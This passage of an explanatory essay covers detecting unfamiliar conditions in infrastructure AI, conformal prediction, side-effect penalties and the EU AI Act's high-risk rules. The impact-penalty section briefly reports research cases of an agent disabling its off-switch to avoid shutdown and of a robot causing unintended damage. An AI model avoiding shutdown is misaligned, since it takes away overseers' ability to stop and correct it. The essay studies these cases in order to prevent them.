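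To make half of the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000. If the errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would achieve this and still catch 98% of unfamiliar cases. But a sensor fault or low sun on a camera usually lasts longer than one reading, so it often causes a second false alarm.

If a crisis makes one decision in 20 unfamiliar, 84% of alarms are real, but there are nearly six times as many as usual. A team staffed for ordinary days would fall behind just when most alarms need an answer, as Waymo's remote assistants did in the blackout.

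### Disagreement between models

BCOOLER rejects uncertain settings when its networks disagree, and that disagreement can also be used to detect unfamiliar conditions. The networks make similar predictions where there are many records, but their predictions diverge where there are few because the data constrain them less.

For example, five demand models might agree to within 500 MW on an ordinary weekday but forecast 122,000, 125,000, 127,000, 131,000 and 135,000 MW for a holiday freeze, a standard deviation of about 4,600 MW. An operator who saw this spread could schedule more reserve or ask a forecaster to search the archive for similar days.

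However, the five models could agree on a forecast that is far too low if each simply adds the usual effects of cold and of a holiday. Combining different kinds of model makes this less likely, but how much less depends on how different their mistakes are.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin around each new prediction, with a stated chance that the margin will contain the true value. It works with any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

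A forecaster sets aside $n$ past days that the model didn't train on and records the size of its error on each. To cover the true value with probability $1-\alpha$, the forecaster sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past days and a target of 90%, this is the 90th error. If it is 3,000 MW and tomorrow's forecast is 110,000 MW, the range is 107,000 to 113,000 MW.

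Tomorrow's error and the 99 past errors make 100 in total. If tomorrow's error is equally likely to hold any rank among them, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires the days to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of seeing them. Days before and after a lockdown are not exchangeable. A sample of 99 ordinary days also wouldn't prepare anyone for an error like that of PJM's forecast, which was off by more than 11,000 MW on the day before Winter Storm Elliott's Saturday morning peak.

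The 90% coverage is also an average over all days. A method could meet it exactly by covering all 90 mild days and none of 10 extreme days, when misses would be worst for a grid operator.

The same idea can set a novelty alarm. If a higher score $s$ means a stranger input, the share

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of past scores at least as high as } s}{n+1}$$

is small when few familiar inputs were as strange. An alarm that sounds when $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000 will be false at most that often for exchangeable data, which is the rate the base-rate example called for. It takes at least 9,999 past cases to reach such a small value. This guarantee covers only false alarms, though. If the score can't tell a burst pipe from a busy morning, the detector will stay within its false-alarm limit and still miss the burst.

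In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version for data that drift. After each forecast, it adjusts the share of past errors that the range may leave out:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $e_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 4.5 percentage points and each success raises it by half a point. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 10%, two misses in a row lower it to 1%, which makes the range much wider. A third miss takes it below zero, and the method then gives an unlimited range. That range is reasonable after three misses, but an operator can't schedule unlimited capacity.

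Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches the target however the data change. With these settings, the gap after $T$ forecasts is at most $19/T$. After a year of daily forecasts, the gap could still be about 5 percentage points, so up to 15% of the forecasts could miss. With a larger $\gamma$, the range adjusts faster but fluctuates more. In 2022, Margaux Zaffran and colleagues, including Yannig Goude from the French lockdown study, tested the method on French electricity prices. They found that the choice of $\gamma$ mattered and proposed combining several values. Like other forms of online adaptation, the method can respond to a change only after some forecasts have missed, so it suits a lockdown better than a two-day freeze.

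### What no detector can learn

These methods leave open whether a better detector could work without assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Fang and colleagues studied this question mathematically for a detector trained only on familiar data and then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single training method, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

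Detection of unfamiliar conditions isn't learnable if every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar conditions is possible, because the two can produce the same readings. For example, heavy morning demand might cause low pressure in 2% of a water network's ordinary readings, and a burst main might produce the same readings. Whether to raise an alarm then depends on how common bursts are. Collecting more records without bursts can't settle this, because those records look the same whether bursts are about to become common or will never happen.

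Detection can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For the standard neural networks in the study, detection is learnable across all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Real sensors have a finite number of readings, but fifty sensors with 4,096 possible readings each have about $4 \times 10^{180}$ combinations, so records can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A combination missing from the records could be dangerous, or it could be harmless and just not have come up yet.

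The researchers also found cases where detection can succeed. One is when inputs are bounded, the detector is suitable, and unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a certain distance from familiar ones. Another is when there are only finitely many familiar distributions and, for each one, a single rule handles all the possible unfamiliar data almost as well as a specialised rule would. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. In a 2024 paper, they found similar limits for the AUC, so the difficulty doesn't come just from choosing a threshold.

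Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful result by relaxing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues required a fixed amount of data to be enough in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri also accept methods that eventually succeed but may need far more data in some cases than in others. Detection is still impossible if the only thing known is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. It becomes possible if there is a known minimum gap between them, or if the probability of one of the two kinds of input changes smoothly from one value to the next. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, a fixed amount of data is enough.

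One detection method applies when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Suppose engineers know that any unfamiliar water temperature differs from every familiar one by more than 1°C. The detector can then accept every reading within 1°C of a recorded one and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as the records cover more of the familiar temperatures. But the method requires the 1°C figure, which the familiar records don't contain.

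Detectors do reasonably well on standard benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the benchmarks may have helpful properties that the impossibility proofs don't assume. Many benchmarks use images. In one that Fang and colleagues describe, the familiar images are handwritten digits and the unfamiliar ones are textures or photographs of places. A burst main that looks like a busy morning, or a funeral procession that looks like slow traffic, is closer to the hard cases, for which Fang and colleagues write that theory is still an open question.

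There is much less evidence from infrastructure. BCOOLER's live trials were too short to show how much its filter contributed. Zaffran and colleagues tested the width of forecast ranges, not whether an alarm would catch a new kind of situation. A city could better estimate how well a detector works by hiding one kind of event from it during training, such as burst mains or football matches, and counting how many it catches afterwards, much like the experiment that removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data. Such a test would still cover only events that someone had thought to hide.

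A good detector would also prevent only some failures. Waymo's San Antonio car, for example, had already detected the flood. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a taxonomy based on 283 reported failures of technology described as using AI or data. Lack of robustness is one of its three kinds of failure after deployment, alongside attacks and unexpected interactions. The taxonomy also includes faulty designs, missing safety features and exaggerated claims, which a detector would not fix.

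### Side effects as a stand-in

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known starting point for work on costs to others. It describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage.

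They therefore suggest discouraging side effects in general. Surroundings usually already suit the people who live in them, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. Avoiding damage to furniture is also useful in many jobs, so a general method might carry over from one robot to another. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue that every model of a complex setting inevitably leaves something out, which is another reason for a general method.

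Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as only a proxy for negative externalities, which are what matters. They write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The proxy is still attractive because a program can measure changes in its surroundings more easily than it can determine who minds them.

The measure has to match the harm, however. One idea is to limit a machine's *empowerment*, roughly how much information its actions carry about what happens next. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts power to a million homes gives the machine at most one bit of empowerment, because the machine can only press it or not. A bystander who writes down everything the machine does would raise its empowerment far more. Limiting empowerment would therefore restrict harmless note-taking more than a blackout, which is the wrong priority for a power grid operator.

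### A penalty for a pumping station

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation. It gives a system a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. The reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

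$R$ is the ordinary reward, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward the system could earn on extra goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal from then on.

A hypothetical pumping station can draw water from a river tonight, when electricity is cheap, or wait. Pumping earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0. The designers give it three extra goals, with these invented values.

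| Extra goal | If it waits | If it pumps | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full reservoir | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| A high river | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A motor in good condition | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 6 |

The penalty is $\lambda \times 6/15 = 0.4\lambda$. With the paper's default of $\lambda = 0.67$, pumping still earns about 0.73, so the station pumps. It waits only if $\lambda$ is above 2.5.

Half of the penalty comes from the fuller reservoir, which is the purpose of pumping. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because a system that avoided being switched off would keep its ability to achieve all its goals. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. The reason is a good one, but it means that useful changes are penalised as much as harmful ones.

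The penalty also does not depend on who is harmed. The river's fall of 2 counts the same whether it dries out a farm's only water intake or nobody uses the river. Without the river gauge, the station would have no data on the river and no goal that depends on it. The other two changes add up to 4 and the other two values to 10, so the penalty would still be $0.4\lambda$ and the station would make the same choice.

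The original tests used five small grid worlds in which a simulated agent could, for example, push a crate into a corner or block a person's path. Even extra goals generated at random prevented many side effects, and as few as five were enough. But these goals covered every state of a tiny world, including the position of the crate, whereas a pumping station's random goals could refer only to things its sensors record.

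The penalty can also understate slow harm. Its simplest version failed a test in which the agent could disable its off-switch. The formula compares acting now with pausing for one step, and since the agent could still disable the switch one step later, doing it now seemed to change very little. In a simplified example from the paper, with the default discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. A station that lowers the groundwater slightly every night could escape most of its penalty for the same reason. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating further ahead, which helps if the simulator is accurate over that period.

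### Doing nothing may be the dangerous choice

The formula assumes that the system can safely do nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that this is often false for machines that need continuous control. A driverless car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. If the pumping station had to keep a low-lying district dry, waiting through a storm would flood the district. The formula would then penalize the station for preventing the flood, because pumping would change so much compared with waiting.

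Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the system with a policy already known to be safe, which most infrastructure has in its conventional controls. But the new system then gets no penalty for harm the old one was already doing, such as lowering a river every summer.

Lindner and colleagues also describe a chemical plant whose software receives a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. The software may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty eventually shuts the plant, and lowering it brings the toxic waste back, so no setting gives the right result. The same penalty would discourage the software from capturing carbon dioxide, even when this would add no cost.

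Even where a good penalty strength exists, it can be hard to find. Engineers often start with a strong penalty and reduce it until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the system from doing nothing to doing harm, because the useful range can be very narrow.

### A price, a limit or a conversation

The alternative is to specify the harm explicitly, using a price or a limit. With a price, the station pays for each hour it lowers the river, like the corrective charge on a residential street. A limit forbids pumping when the river is below a set level. Both can produce the same choice, as they did for the data centre's cooling water. Lindner and colleagues note that the strength of a penalty can be read as the price implied by a limit.

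A charge for pumping and a minimum river level have different effects when conditions change. Suppose pumping at night usually saves $5 an hour and the charge is $20 an hour, so the station waits. Before a morning of very expensive electricity, pumping saves $80 an hour, so the station pays the charge and pumps even if the river is almost dry. A limit would prevent this, but when the river is a centimetre above the limit, only the charge discourages pumping. A utility can use both, though the limit is more important if a small further drop would make wells fail, and the charge is more useful if the harm grows steadily.

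Neither method helps with a harm the designers don't know about. Somebody has to learn that there are wells beside the river before choosing a level or a price. Amodei and colleagues say that the real aim is to understand the interests of everyone affected, but that practical systems are far from doing this. Lindner and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the penalty, where the system asks its designer for feedback when the penalty is high.

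For infrastructure, the people affected are often better to ask than the designer. The farmer knows when the wells run low, and the fire department knows which streets its trucks need. They can't answer a query every five minutes, so most of this consultation has to happen before the system starts, with a way to reopen it when something changes. Consultation can also leave out affected people, as when Leonia's leaders listened to residents who wanted less traffic while the neighbouring town had no vote.

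| Approach | What somebody has to provide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for change | A safe baseline and a strength | Discourages good changes and ignores who is harmed |
| Price | The cost of each unit of harm | Too low, so the software pays it |
| Hard limit | A safe level and a sensor | Ignores harm within the limit, or leaves no permitted action |
| Consultation | Time and a way to reach people | Slow, and misses those nobody thought to ask |

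### Rough measures of wider effects

Many costs have no obvious unit of measurement. In the Berkeley dissertation *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) looks for workable measures of how fleets of automated vehicles affect the places they serve. The dissertation groups these effects into six areas: physical and economic mobility, the environment, local community needs, infrastructure, commercial activity and traffic laws.

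One example is how a fleet's routing algorithm affects access to healthy food. Gilbert assumes that people choose the healthy shop if it takes only a little longer to reach than the nearest unhealthy one. A household scores 1 if its travel times under the algorithm meet this condition, and 0 otherwise. The share of households that score 1 is a rough measure of the routing's effect on diet.

Suppose people will accept up to 5 extra minutes of travel to reach a healthy shop. A household that is 12 minutes from the healthy shop and 6 from the unhealthy one scores 0, because the gap is 6 minutes. If better routing cuts the trip to the healthy shop to 10 minutes, the gap falls to 4 and the household scores 1. But the household also scores 1 if the software instead lengthens the trip to the unhealthy shop to 8 minutes, so the measure can improve even though nobody reaches either shop faster.

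Gilbert acknowledges this and says that some people would find such routing paternalistic, but still argues in the dissertation that a simple measure of an external cost is better than none. Gilbert draws a comparison with the Human Development Index in development economics, which combines life expectancy, education and living standards. The index is crude, but it helped turn attention away from national income alone.

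This is convincing for measures that people use to monitor a fleet, but less so for measures that software maximises, because an optimiser will raise the score in whatever way is easiest, including the longer trip to the unhealthy shop. A city could begin by publishing the measure and add it to the objective only after seeing how it works in practice. For robotaxis, a useful first measure would be how many minutes each stopped car blocks a lane, which San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for after the blackout. Gilbert's models are sketches, and the dissertation chapter on them doesn't test whether a fleet using them would leave anyone better off.

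Some effects take years to appear. If automated vehicles make long commutes easier, people may move further out, and builders will put up homes there. Gilbert proposes modelling where people would choose to live under each routing algorithm. Because no single trip causes a suburb to grow, a penalty that compares one action with doing nothing for a moment would miss this effect.

### What the EU AI Act requires

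The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act as adopted defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text gives the examples of water-pressure monitoring systems and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

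The category is narrower than the list of sectors suggests, because the same introductory text describes these components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. Software that chooses the cheapest hours to run a pump may therefore fall outside the category, although a lawyer could argue that it qualifies if its failure would endanger people. Navigation apps and office cooling probably don't qualify. The software that drives a robotaxi mostly comes under separate vehicle-approval law.

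For systems that qualify, the main duties correspond fairly well to the first problem. Providers must manage known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings, and may use backups or fail-safe plans for this. They must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it.

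The Act doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms, so a supplier could give an operator a stop button and a screen on which 99% of the alarms are false. The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output, but that awareness won't help much if they have 10,000 alarms to answer. The Act's effect will depend largely on technical standards and on how strictly authorities interpret "appropriate" oversight.

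These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use before that date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

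The Act does much less about costs to others. Providers have to manage the risk of a water shortage that endangers health, but they mostly don't have to manage ordinary delays, noise, higher electricity bills or extra traffic unless these become serious enough to affect safety or a fundamental right. They have to report serious harm to property or the environment, but only after it happens. Reducing a system's everyday environmental impact is left to voluntary codes.

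The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring operators to find out who else their systems could harm, but critical infrastructure is exempt. Other laws, such as pollution limits and permits for taking water, fill part of the gap. If the station's permit sets a minimum river level, the software has to keep to that limit, but the permit protects the farmer's wells only if whoever wrote it knew about them.
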